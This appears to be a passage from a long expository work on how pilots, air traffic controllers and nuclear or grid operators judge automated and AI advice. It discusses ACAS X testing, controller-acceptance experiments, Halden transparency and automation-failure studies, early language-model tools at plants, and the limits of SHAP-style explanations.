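Test flights alone cannot show that such a system prevents collisions. The world's jets fly about 75 million hours a year and, at today's rate of one collision per 650 million flight hours, would collide about once in almost nine years. Developers therefore simulate dangerous encounters. Kochenderfer and colleagues replayed more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had given an order, and used radar data to generate many artificial ones. They also tested the system against pilot errors, controller errors and encounters designed to be hard to resolve.

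In simulated encounters, TCAS reduced the risk of a near collision to 9.0% of what it was without any collision avoidance system. The new system, ACAS X, reduced it to 4.8%, removing nearly half of the risk that remained with TCAS. ACAS X also gave about 40% fewer alerts overall. For aircraft that were intentionally 500 feet apart vertically, alerts fell from 42,079 to 18,598.

But ACAS X gave 10,363 alerts to aircraft approaching parallel runways, compared with 7,580 from TCAS. The engineers had not included such approaches in the model they used to compute the table. A later extension, ACAS Xo, deals with them separately.

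The developers were evaluating an early version of their own system, and they tested and adjusted it six times on the same sets of encounters, so some of the improvement may be specific to those sets. The artificial encounters and the table also both depend on assumptions about how aircraft move, and tests on those encounters would not reveal a mistake common to both. Replaying real encounters partly guards against this. Developers have since simulated billions of flight hours, according to *ACAS X*, a page from the Massachusetts computing centre MGHPCC, but more hours do not correct a wrong assumption.

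In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories in the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2017), Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues used formal verification to check the table without trying to explain it. They worked out the positions and speeds at which each order keeps two aircraft apart, given stated assumptions about how the pilot responds and what the other aircraft does. They proved this mathematically, used a computer to check the proof, and compared the result with the orders in the table.

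In some situations, the ACAS X table gave an order that Jeannin and colleagues had not proved safe. The aircraft would not necessarily collide, because ACAS X can strengthen or reverse an order a few seconds later, and their extended proof covers such changes. But each disagreement gives engineers a specific table entry to examine, which random simulation might never reach. Engineers with months to examine the table can therefore refute it in Michie's sense, though the pilot cannot.

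*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) allowed airlines to use ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, instead of the current version of TCAS. EUROCONTROL wrote in April 2025 that it was still unclear when the first aircraft would fly with it in Europe, because some components needed approval and manufacturers had not said when they would supply them.

### Why pilots can obey without knowing the reason

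Most TCAS orders are unnecessary, but obeying all of them is reasonable. An unnecessary climb disturbs the passengers, uses some fuel and makes work for the controller. Even if only one order in 1,000 prevented a collision, obeying would still be right as long as a collision was more than 1,000 times as bad as a needless climb, and it is surely much worse than that. The Patriot crews had no precaution with such minor consequences, because they could not recall a missile fired at a friendly aircraft.

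TCAS and ACAS Xa also have a narrow task. They choose among a few vertical manoeuvres that pilots already know how to fly, and the pilot has to remember one rule. Engineers can test both systems on enormous numbers of encounters, knowing what counts as a failure. A system that recommended when to shut down a reactor would have to handle far more kinds of situation, with far fewer recorded cases to learn from, so the good record of TCAS is weak evidence that operators should obey such a system.

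Pilots do need to know whether the system is working and where it does not apply. In September 2006 a Boeing 737 and a small business jet collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. Both aircraft had TCAS, but the business jet's transponder had stopped operating without its crew noticing. As a result, the Boeing's TCAS could not detect the jet, and the jet's own TCAS was in standby. Like FirstEnergy's operators in Ohio, neither crew heard an alarm. ACAS Xa warns pilots if the transponder unexpectedly goes into standby.

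TCAS also gives no climb or descend orders close to the ground. In January 2025 an airliner landing in Washington collided with an army helicopter at about 300 feet, and 67 people died. The airliner's crew had heard the warning "Traffic, traffic" some 20 seconds earlier, but they were too low for TCAS to order a manoeuvre. After such a warning, pilots must find the other aircraft and decide what to do, which can be very hard at night.

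### Controllers who have time to disagree

Controllers usually learn of a conflict much earlier than pilots do. At a 1985 workshop, Paul Neumann of the FAA described plans for software that would predict conflicts about 20 minutes ahead and suggest up to four solutions if the controller asked for help (Transportation Research Board, *Artificial Intelligence and the Air Traffic Control System*, 1986). At a later stage, the software would automatically work out solutions, which had to be "acceptable and understandable" to controllers. In the final stage, the computer would send instructions to pilots without involving a controller.

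The FAA cancelled much of the wider programme in 1994, but American centres still got the conflict prediction software. It warns controllers of conflicts up to 20 minutes ahead and lets them test a route change before giving it to the pilot. NATS has used similar tools, called iFACTS, at its Swanwick centre in England since 2011. In both cases the computer mainly finds the problem and checks the solution, and the controller thinks of the solution. Woods preferred this division of work.

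Researchers had found early on that solutions were harder to introduce than predictions. Elias (1985), in *Potential Use of Artificial Intelligence Techniques in Air Traffic Control*, reported from experience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that controllers had little trouble with an algorithm they never saw, such as one that tracks aircraft on radar. An algorithm that took part in their decisions about conflicts often clashed with the way they worked, even if it was otherwise excellent, and some test subjects regarded it as a hindrance. So controllers objected to a machine doing part of their job in a different way, rather than to opacity by itself.

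Rejecting a good solution is less serious here than in most control rooms, because two aircraft on crossing paths can usually avoid each other in several ways, and a controller who dislikes one can use another. Few mistaken rejections would end in error, so *h* is small in the earlier formula for total errors. The main harm is lost time. If a controller needs 40 seconds to solve a conflict alone and 20 seconds to check the computer's solution, and must solve the conflict alone after rejecting it, the average time in seconds with the computer is 20 + 40 × (the share rejected). The advice then saves time only if the controller accepts more than half of it.

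### A machine that copies the controller

If controllers reject advice because it differs from their own methods, they should be more willing to accept it from a machine that works as they do. Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst tested this in a European project called MUFASA, reported in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?* (2014). Sixteen experienced controllers first solved simulated conflicts by hand. In a later session they received solutions that they believed came from a computer. Some were replays of their own earlier solutions, and others were a colleague's different but also safe solutions to the same conflicts. The researchers rotated the traffic picture and changed the names on it so that the controllers would not recognise the conflicts.

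Controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster than they did with their colleagues' solutions, but they also rejected some of their own.

The experiment does not establish that controllers are prejudiced against machines, because a controller may solve the same conflict differently on another day, particularly when several solutions are about equally good. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how often controllers repeat their own solution when nobody advises them. If they do so in only three cases out of four, that inconsistency would be enough to explain why they rejected a quarter of the replays.

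MAHALO, a later European project (2020 to 2022), also studied transparency. Its researchers trained a machine-learning system on controllers' recorded solutions. Professional controllers then received advice that followed their own style, the group's typical style, or a calculation of the best solution. The display showed the proposed solution alone, with a diagram of the safe and unsafe options, or with both the diagram and a written explanation.

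Neither matching the advice to a controller's own style nor explaining it more fully consistently made controllers more willing to accept it. This counts against a simple reading of MUFASA, in which designers need only copy the user, and against the idea that controllers reject advice mainly because nobody has explained it to them. A controller may understand a solution and still prefer another. Explanations might nonetheless help controllers tell good advice from bad, which acceptance does not measure.

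MUFASA could not measure that either, because all of its advice was safe. Like the experiments of Muggleton and colleagues, it would have needed some faulty advice, such as solutions that create a new conflict with a third aircraft ten minutes later.

Such faults might be harder to catch when the machine's solutions resemble the controller's own. People can check a familiar kind of solution quickly, but they may also check it less carefully. A machine trained on a controller's past decisions will also tend to miss the same things. If the controller habitually overlooks slow-climbing aircraft, the machine may too, and the two will agree when both are wrong. Controllers will disagree more often with a machine that uses a different method, but some of those disagreements will be about real mistakes.

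## Experiments on showing nuclear operators what the automation is doing

In the MAHALO trials, fuller explanations did not consistently make air traffic controllers more willing to accept a machine's advice. The controllers judged one proposal at a time, whereas a nuclear crew supervises many automatic devices at once, most of which act without needing approval. Since 1997, researchers at Halden in Norway have studied how crews work with this automation, and whether they run a plant better when the displays show what the automation is doing.

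The Halden laboratory, part of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), has three full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant instead of a single system. According to IFE (2022), one represents a modern pressurised-water reactor, another a Swedish boiling-water reactor, and the third an imagined future station with 12 small reactors. Professional crews run the simulated plant from a control room, while researchers in a gallery control the scenario, watch the crew and evaluate its performance. This setup is far closer to real work than most experiments on automation, but licensed crews are scarce, so the samples are small.

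### Showing the automation in the background

Engineers use the word "transparency" in two nearly opposite senses. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) calls them "seeing into" and "seeing through". Designers of computer networks use the second sense, in which a system is transparent if people can use it without noticing it is there. MCAS, the function missing from the 737 MAX manuals, was transparent in this sense. Skraaning and colleagues reproduce emails between MCAS's developers and the regulator as evidence that this was deliberate. The Halden experiments concern the first sense, in which operators can observe the automation's goals, activities and effects.

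Much of a nuclear plant's automation acts on single components. An interlock, for example, may prevent a pump from starting while the valve that feeds it is closed. An operator who presses the start button and gets no response could waste several minutes looking for a fault in the pump, unless the display shows that the interlock is blocking it.

Halden's early results depended heavily on how the researchers designed the display. Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002), in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, reported two experiments in which licensed operators handled two types of automation malfunction. One interface showed explicitly, in graphics and words, what the automatic system was doing, while with the other, operators had to infer it. The first experiment found no clear effect on how well the operators and the automation performed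 together, but it pointed to specific changes in the design. The second found a clear effect, and Britt and colleagues recommended ways to design explicit feedback. A plant owner therefore has no reason to expect a new display to help just because it is described as "transparent".

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), by Gyrd Skraaning of IFE and Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto, brings together a larger set of results, from three experiments with licensed crews in full-scope simulators. In the first two, the displays showed what component-level automation, such as interlocks, controllers and protective systems, was doing. Crews seemed to perform better with these displays. In the third, the automation took over the steps of a procedure and separate displays showed what it was doing, but the benefits did not appear.

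Some of these results may come from the same sessions as the 2002 results, so counting them all as separate experiments would be risky. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) shows that Halden ran its full-scope automation experiments between 1997 and 2010 and reanalysed the data years later.

The third experiment is the most relevant to Michie's warning, because a computer that carries out a procedure is closer to the machines he had in mind than an interlock is. One possible reason for the result is that crews already know their procedures, which makes automation that follows them easier to predict without a display. An interlock, by contrast, acts out of sight and can override an operator's action, so displaying it gives the crew new information. Alternatively, the separate displays may have competed with the plant's own displays for the crew's attention.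 The experiments cannot separate these explanations, because the kind of automation and the kind of display changed together. A further experiment could put the same information about the procedure directly into the plant displays.

### Current action, reasons and expected outcome

Designers also have to decide what to show. The best-known scheme comes from Jessie Chen and colleagues, who developed it for people working with computer agents in military command. It has three levels. The first shows the automation's current actions and goals, the second adds the reasoning behind them, and the third adds its predictions of what will happen next.

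A designer might apply the scheme as follows to an automatic test of a nuclear plant's relief valves, in which the computer briefly opens each valve, checks the flow and closes it again. The messages and figures are invented.

| Level | Message to the operator | What the operator learns if the valve sticks open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current action | Closing relief valve 2, step 6 of 9 | Nothing, because the computer is indeed trying to close it |
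| 2. Reasons | The valve has been open for 10 seconds, as the test requires, and the flow was normal | Nothing, because the reasons are still true |
| 3. Expected outcome | Pressure should stop falling within 5 seconds, and the pipe beyond the valve should start to cool within 2 minutes | Something is wrong, because the pressure keeps falling |

The first message, like the panel light at Three Mile Island, shows only the command sent to the valve. The third comes closest to what Michie and Johnston meant by a refutable decision, because it includes a prediction that the plant's behavior could prove wrong. But the prediction has to be about a reading that doesn't depend on the valve's own indicator. If the message predicted only that the indicator for valve 2 would change to "closed", a misleading indicator would make that prediction come true even if the valve stayed open.

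Reasons would be more useful in other failures. Suppose the computer skips a valve because a faulty sensor shows the pressure as too low for the test. If the message gives the low pressure as the reason, an operator can check it against a second gauge. If the computer has unexpectedly moved on to another test, the first level is enough to reveal it. So no single level is best for every failure, but operators would not always have time to read all of them. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, the 45 words in the table's three messages would take about 11 seconds to read at each step, longer than some steps would last.

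The evidence for Chen's scheme is mixed. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments that had tried to validate it, all on military decision aids. People sometimes performed better with more transparency, but performance did not always follow the predicted trend from level to level. Effects on workload were mostly weak or statistically insignificant, though one experiment found large effects on some kinds of workload. Results for trust were sometimes compelling and sometimes held only in particular blocks of data. Three experiments did not report on situation awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to follow. Of the others, one found small improvements and another found none.

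Skraaning and colleagues also found that designers had interpreted the levels differently, so information that belonged to one level could appear in a display meant for another. When an experiment with such a display finds no benefit, the scheme may be wrong or the display may not have followed it. The weak effects on workload are fairly good news for designers, though, because an obvious objection to transparent displays is that they give busy people more to read.

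Experiments on response time show why speed alone is a poor measure of whether transparency helps. *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023) reports that people with more transparent automation made decisions faster and spent less effort verifying its recommendations. The paper counts both as benefits. In a control room, less checking would be a benefit only if operators still caught the machine's errors. When missions carried more risk, people verified more and had a higher workload, but they also got better at rejecting wrong advice. A reactor crew would probably prefer to do the extra work and be better at rejecting wrong advice.

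Operators may also benefit more from learning how a machine works before they use it than from reading extra information about each recommendation. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, gave people an imperfect computer aid for avoiding collisions between ships. In one experiment, some learned from the instructions which features of the situation the aid used, and they followed its advice more often and did better at the task. In a second experiment, showing a confidence estimate beside each recommendation did not help. The task was simplified, but the result favours the kind of general knowledge that reactor operators must already show in their licence examination.

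### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Better displays matter more if automation makes people worse at handling its failures, as many researchers believe it does. They claim that a higher degree of automation, meaning that the machine does more of the work or the deciding, improves performance and reduces workload while everything functions, but that people who have relied on more automation do worse when it fails. The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

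The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues, which combined 18 studies. Every study compared different degrees of automation and measured how well people did the automated task, plus either their performance when the automation unexpectedly failed or their situation awareness beforehand. With more automation, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people lost situation awareness and coped less well with failures. Few of the studies involved professionals in complex workplaces. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this an obvious drawback in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020).

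Even if the effect is real, it does not follow that designers should automate less. Suppose, with invented figures, that crews make errors in 1% of routine tasks with a highly automated procedure and 2% with a simpler one. When the automation fails, they make errors in 60% of tasks with the highly automated procedure and 20% with the simpler one. The two procedures produce the same number of errors when the automation fails in a share *p* of tasks, where

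0.01 × (1 − *p*) = 0.4 × *p*, so *p* ≈ 2.4%.

The highly automated procedure is better as long as the automation fails less often than about once in 41 tasks. If an error made during an automation failure does ten times as much harm as one made during routine operation, the limit falls to about once in 400. A designer therefore needs to know how often the automation will fail and how badly people cope when it does.

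In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether the existing data were good enough to guide the design of complex workplaces. They then tested the lumberjack effect on professionals in a Halden experiment, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews in a full-scope simulator followed realistic procedures to test the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. The failure in the experiment was a valve that did not close.

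Under the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation should have less situation awareness, a lower workload and more trouble handling the failure. Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness improved as automation increased, and they did not observe the expected effects on workload or handling the failure. They concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

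### The dispute over the Halden result

The most serious objection from Wickens and colleagues is that the valve failed while the automation, a computerised procedure system, kept working. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, so better performance with more automation would not be surprising. A proper test would have required the procedure system itself to stop, recommend a wrong step or fail to report a problem. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether the automation had helped crews in the first place. According to Wickens and colleagues, the researchers did not originally plan it to test the lumberjack effect.

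The measure of situation awareness was also unusual because it tested whether operators knew which readings were most important in the current state of the plant, but not whether they knew what those readings showed. An operator can know that the position of a relief valve is important and still believe that an open valve is closed.

Wickens and colleagues also doubted that the experiment was large enough. It had eight crews in each condition, and the same crews worked under different conditions. A statistical test that only counts how many crews got worse would reach the usual threshold of significance only if all eight did. If more automation harmed three crews out of four, all eight would get worse in only 0.75⁸, or about 10%, of such experiments. Tests that also use the size of each change are more sensitive, but with eight crews they can still miss a real effect.

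Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues have the better case about the specific model, because a test of how people cope with failing automation needs automation that fails. But the experiment still bears on whether handing a procedure to a computer leaves a crew less able to deal with a stuck valve. It found no sign of this, which is mildly reassuring for plants that want to computerise their procedures.

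The disagreement between Halden and the laboratory studies may have other causes too. Licensed operators know how the plant should respond, so they can notice a fault even if they have lost track of the automation. A student who first saw the task that morning has little to rely on except the automation. A realistic control room also provides more clues, such as alarms and related readings.

Teamwork could also matter. If each of three operators had a 50% chance of missing a fault and they watched independently, all three would miss it 12.5% of the time. Real crews gain less because they look at the same displays and influence one another. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to test students and licensed operators on the same task and failure, with some in each group working alone and others in crews.

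### Operators' opinions and their performance

The crews in the procedure experiment also rated how far they felt "out of the loop", meaning cut off from what the automation and the plant were doing. They felt more out of the loop with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts, and the trend was statistically reliable, but their measured performance did not get worse. Jamieson and Skraaning gave more weight to performance, while Wickens and colleagues thought the ratings deserved more attention because they addressed the question most directly.

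The crews may have been right. Operators can feel that they are losing track of a system well before they make a mistake as a result, and the scenario did not include the kind of failure where this would matter most. They may also have been repeating a belief common in the industry, that automation leaves operators out of the loop.

Other nuclear research gives reasons to be careful with such ratings. Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *Differences Between Hard Panel and Glass Top Simulator Ergonomics, Workload, and Usability*, review earlier experiments on touchscreens for the NRC. In one, operators preferred a touchscreen but performed worse with it than with a mouse or a trackpad. In another, students and operators reported a lower workload with a touchscreen than with a keyboard and mouse, but recordings of their brain activity and heart rate indicated a higher one. These participants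 judged touchscreens too favourably, whereas the Halden crews may have judged their technology too harshly. An operator's opinion of a display, good or bad, is therefore weak evidence of how well it works.

Experimenters can partly get round this by measuring the same thing in several ways. In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (2025), Schreck, Matthews and colleagues compared levels of automation for an emergency procedure. They combined questionnaires on workload and trust with physiological measurements and a second task done at the same time. The second task is useful because busy people tend to do it badly, whatever they say about their workload.

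### How much of a procedure to computerise

Besides displaying the text of a paper procedure, a computer-based one can keep the operator's place, check that they have selected the right component, do calculations and show only the steps that apply. Some versions also let operators control the plant from the same screen, and the most automated ones carry out the steps themselves. Automatic place-keeping is an improvement because users of at least one early system lost their place.

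Each of these functions also takes over something that operators used to do. An operator using a paper procedure can see the steps that seem not to apply and may notice that one of them does. If the computer has hidden that step because of a faulty reading, the operator has to suspect a mistake without seeing the step. Software that suppresses unimportant alarms creates the same problem.

Adding functions to a computer-based procedure does not always improve performance. Hall and colleagues (2023) compared three types and found only partial support for their predictions. The simplest type resembles a paper procedure on a screen. Some of the benefits appeared with procedures that showed live plant readings but did not include the controls. Having to go to a separate control may give operators a moment to think about what they are doing, though the result does not establish this.

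A newer experiment supports using more automation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, simulated the control of a steam generator and compared how different degrees of automation affected operators' performance. The best overall results came from "consensual operation", in which person and machine have to agree, and "high automation". This is consistent with the lumberjack effect, which also predicts that more automation will help with ordinary control tasks. The dispute is about what happens when the automation goes wrong.

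### Failures in which every part works

Researchers cannot resolve that dispute until they agree on what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions can be too narrow or too broad, and they use three aviation events to challenge the narrow ones. In the 737 MAX accidents, the flight-control software MCAS worked as designed but received false information from a sensor. An experimenter who counted only broken software or hardware as a failure would leave out these accidents, which are among the most important cases.

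Skraaning's list of "systemic" failures includes several that have appeared in other industries. A faulty sensor may cause automation to behave erratically, as with MCAS. Automation may hide a fault in the plant, as Bainbridge described. Two automatic systems may work against each other, or one may operate in conditions its designers never intended. In all these cases, a diagnostic check on the automation alone might find nothing wrong.

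This wider definition is sensible, but it does not fully answer the objection to the procedure experiment. MCAS took a harmful action when it received bad data, whereas the procedure system at Halden apparently continued to provide sound support when the valve stuck. Both are failures in a system that includes automation, but only the MCAS failure tests whether people can recognise and resist a machine that is doing the wrong thing.

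Halden has since begun experiments designed around systemic failures. They use a compact simulator of one small reactor, with its original displays and automatic functions, and test one operator at a time. In the scenarios, the automation may keep operating toward its set goals without detecting a fault in the plant, mask the fault from the operator or counteract another automatic system. The researchers want to measure how such failures affect operators and then test ways of helping them. IFE's *Enlarged Halden HTO Programme Review Group (EHPRG) meeting 2025* (2024) lists a presentation on the second of these experiments, along with one on "rethinking" automation transparency.

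If licensed operators cope well when tested alone, teamwork cannot be what protected the crews in the earlier Halden study. If they cope badly, the reason could be the lack of colleagues or the harder kind of failure, and only a comparison with full crews on the same scenarios would show which. Lone operators may also become more common. Reactor developers are considering remote operation and control rooms that run several reactors at once, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* (2026). Operators there would have few physical cues and would depend almost entirely on their displays to notice that something was wrong.

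## Learned models and language models as advisers in control rooms

The automation in the Halden experiments follows rules that engineers wrote and that somebody can look up. A learned model is made without anyone writing its rules. A computer adjusts thousands or billions of numbers until the model gives good answers on a set of examples, and those numbers mean as little to a reader as Thompson's chess table. A language model is a learned model trained mainly on text. Unlike the chess table, it will produce a fluent reason for any answer it gives.

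### What plants and grids use in late 2026

Most American nuclear plants now have language models but do not use them to control the reactors. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting the magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that nearly all of the country's 94 reactors have been offered AI tools this year and that most have accepted. The article stresses that the language models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

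Language models at nuclear plants are used mainly to search documents. In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which it developed with industry groups. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two tools, one that answers questions using regulations, standards and technical reports, and one that finds records of similar events at other plants. Atomic Canyon had already installed a related product at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, where staff were to use it to comply with regulations, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025).

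Document search can still matter for safety. Three people had worked out the trap at Three Mile Island more than a year before the accident, but no crew knew of it. A good search tool might have helped, but only if someone had filed the memos where the tool could find them and someone else had thought to search.

The industry also wants NIVA to help with troubleshooting. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), a presentation to an NRC symposium, lists "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions" among NIVA's uses. Atomic Canyon aimed to start a pilot of this tool before the end of 2026. A plan for a degraded pump is advice, and a wrong plan is harder to spot than a wrong document. Austin's slides carry a warning that every screenshot shows unverified output.

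Software can also detect faults by watching live readings and reporting when something is wrong. PRO-AID, from Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, does this for nuclear plants. According to Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, it combines automated reasoning, which applies mathematical logic to knowledge about the plant, with language models that explain the fault to staff. No commercial nuclear plant had adopted PRO-AID by April 2025.

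The best-documented case of advice given while the system is running is GridOptions, a tool in the control room of TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. It identifies lines that may become overloaded within the next 24 hours and offers operators several plans for rerouting the power. They choose a plan, or none, and carry it out themselves. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) calls GridOptions one of the first AI-based tools of its kind in a control room, and describes such use as "still in its infancy".

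GridOptions is less opaque than the label "AI" suggests. According to *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* (2025), it screens possible plans with fast power-flow calculations based on ordinary physics. So its success is not yet evidence that operators can work with a learned model.

Learned models directly control a few industrial processes. In 2022 Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, reported that one had run a distillation column at a chemical plant for 35 days, and the plant's owner later adopted it for regular use. Nuclear work is at an earlier stage. Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, trained a small language model to control a reactor in a simulator. Larson (2026), in *Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center*, describes plans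 to automate reactor control with AI at American national laboratories. Engineers at Purdue University have adjusted a real reactor's power remotely and automatically, a first for the United States according to Patel (2026) in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*. Automatic control does not require a learned model, however.

### Students at a simulated chemical plant

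The most detailed human trials of AI advice in a control room used a simulated formaldehyde plant. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) divided 92 volunteers into four groups. Most of the volunteers were master's students in chemical engineering, and some were staff who knew the process. The first group had a plain alarm list and paper procedures. The second had alarms sorted by importance, the third also had procedures on a screen, and the fourth also had an AI adviser.

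The adviser detected a fault early, warned of its consequences and listed the steps to recover. These steps were a shortened version of the written procedure, adapted to the state of the plant.

Each participant faced three faults. In the first two, the pressure in a methanol tank fell, and they had to adjust the nitrogen supply by hand or switch to a backup. In the third, part of the cooling system failed and set off a flood of alarms. Participants couldn't repair it from the control room, so they had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes while a colleague in the field fixed it.

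| Improvement | Effect in the two simpler scenarios | Effect in the alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms sorted by importance | Fewer alarms in one scenario | Fewer errors, and the reactor stayed under control for longer |
| Procedures on screen | Faster response in one scenario | No clear benefit |
| AI adviser | Faster reaction and recovery in both, and fewer alarms | No clear benefit |

The AI adviser clearly saved time when there was one problem with a known remedy, but it helped little in the alarm flood, when people most needed help. It did not significantly change the error rate in any scenario.

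The adviser may still have prevented some errors. After exclusions, each group in this comparison had only 21 people, so even a fall from six failures to two would not have been statistically significant. The benefit of sorted alarms is also uncertain. Amazu and colleagues made nearly 100 statistical comparisons, and about five would pass the usual threshold by luck if none of the improvements had any effect. The fall in errors only just passed that threshold, whereas the AI adviser's effect on speed was so strong that it is very unlikely to be luck.

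An earlier paper, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), used the same simulator to compare 47 people with and without the adviser. Many of them were probably also in the later study, so the two papers are not independent evidence. Those with the adviser acted faster and reported less workload, but they did not leave the plant in a better state.

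Participants with the adviser also had lower situation awareness than those without it. According to the paper's abstract, the adviser increased awareness. That claim may rest on a pattern within the AI group, where people who attended more closely to the advice were also more aware of the plant. But the comparison between the groups is the better guide to an adviser's effect, and it suggests that the adviser made people faster but less aware. This may be because they tended to look at the suggestion box instead of the written procedure, as eye-tracking showed. In one scenario they also opened fewer procedures. Some checked the advice against the procedure, but others followed only the advice.

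This would be a good way to save time if the advice were always right. Abbas and colleagues assumed that the adviser's recommended settings were optimal and counted any departure from them as human error, so a participant who rejected a mistaken recommendation would have been marked wrong.

The adviser had a safeguard against errors in its learned model. A cause-and-effect diagram built by experts first identified the fault and gave a range for the correct setting. The learned model then suggested an exact value, which participants saw only if it fell within the range. Suppose the diagram gives a valve opening of 40% to 50%. The operator would see a suggestion of 47%, but if the model suggested 62%, the operator would see only the range. An operator can rely on such a suggestion without understanding the learned model, because the readable diagram limits the damage that model can do. The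 safeguard fails if the diagram has identified the wrong fault, since the range will then be wrong too.

### Nuclear and grid trials

Abbas and colleagues also summarise a nuclear study in which 32 graduate students used an aid that identified the right procedure for an abnormal event. Errors and decision time both fell by 25%. More recently, Xiao, Tong and colleagues built software that reads a written procedure and clicks through the control screens to carry it out (*AutoGraph*, 2025). They tested it on a full-scope simulator of a Chinese plant with two gas-cooled reactors and reported large savings in time. Their human participants were six graduate students, who were offered a reward for finishing first.

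None of these four studies used licensed operators, and it is hard to guess which way this biases the results. Novices have more to gain from an adviser, so it may save a real crew less time. Novices are also less able to tell when the advice is wrong, but nobody measured that.

Grid researchers have mostly tested the software without people. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) tested a software controller on a simulated 186-line power network named after AI4REALNET, a European project on AI for grids, railways and air traffic. Each scenario covered a week in five-minute steps. The controller kept the network running to the end in 706 of 764 scenarios, compared with 152 for a controller that did nothing.

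The controller still failed in 58 scenarios, about one in 13, and the benchmark does not measure whether an operator would have foreseen those failures. When the researchers removed one optimisation component, the controller failed in 89 scenarios that it had completed before, but completed 14 in which the full version had failed. The component therefore helps overall but does harm in some scenarios, and an operator who knows only the average result cannot tell which ones.

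### Scoring each sensor's contribution

Engineers have tried to make learned models less opaque by adding explanations. The most common kind scores each reading by how much it moved the model towards its answer. For example, if a model monitoring a cooling system reported an 88% chance of a leak, the explanation would show how much each reading contributed to that estimate.

| Reading | Contribution to the score for a leak |
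|---|---|
| Starting value, before any readings | −3.0 |
| Coolant flow is very low | +4.0 |
| Pipe temperature is slightly high | +1.0 |
| Tank level is slightly low | +0.5 |
| Pressure is normal | −0.5 |
| Total | 2.0 |

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + *e*^(−score)), turns the total of 2.0 into a probability of 88%. We can easily verify that low flow is the reason for the diagnosis. If we replace the flow reading with a normal one that contributes nothing, the total drops to −2.0 and the probability to 12%.

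Suppose that nothing is leaking and dirt has blocked the flow meter. Every figure in the table is still correct, because the table describes how the model got from the readings to the diagnosis, not how the plant produced the readings. An explanation can therefore be accurate about the model even when the diagnosis is wrong.

The scores are still useful to an operator who has other evidence. They show that the diagnosis depends almost entirely on one meter, so the operator has reason to doubt that meter, and a second meter or the pump's power consumption might show whether its reading is right. An experienced operator might also notice that the tank level contributed only 0.5, although a real leak should drain the tank.

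Scores are less helpful when the model's training examples did not include the actual fault. A clogged filter, like a leak, reduces the flow. A model trained on leaks but not on clogged filters may diagnose a clogged filter as a leak and give the same scores as it would for a leak. Those scores explain why the model diagnosed a leak rather than a healthy system, but the operator needs to know why the fault is a leak rather than a clogged filter, which the model cannot explain.

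Real models seldom just add up their readings, which makes the scores harder to interpret. A popular method called SHAP uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing winnings among a team. It introduces the readings one at a time, in every possible order, and scores each reading by its average effect on the model's output.

Low pressure combined with a high water level in the pressurizer misled the crew at Three Mile Island. A model might put the chance of boiling in the core at 90% when both are present and at 10% otherwise. If we add the low pressure first, the estimate stays at 10%, and the high water level then raises it by 80 points. If we add the water level first, the low pressure accounts for all 80 points. Averaged over the two orders, each contributes 40 points.

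An operator might reasonably read this as two separate pieces of evidence, each worth 40 points. If the level gauge proved faulty, the operator would expect the chance to fall from 90% to 50%, but the model's estimate would fall to 10%. The scores are correct by their own definition, but this natural reading of them is wrong. A display that stated the combination in words, "low pressure together with a high level", would be more useful than the numbers.

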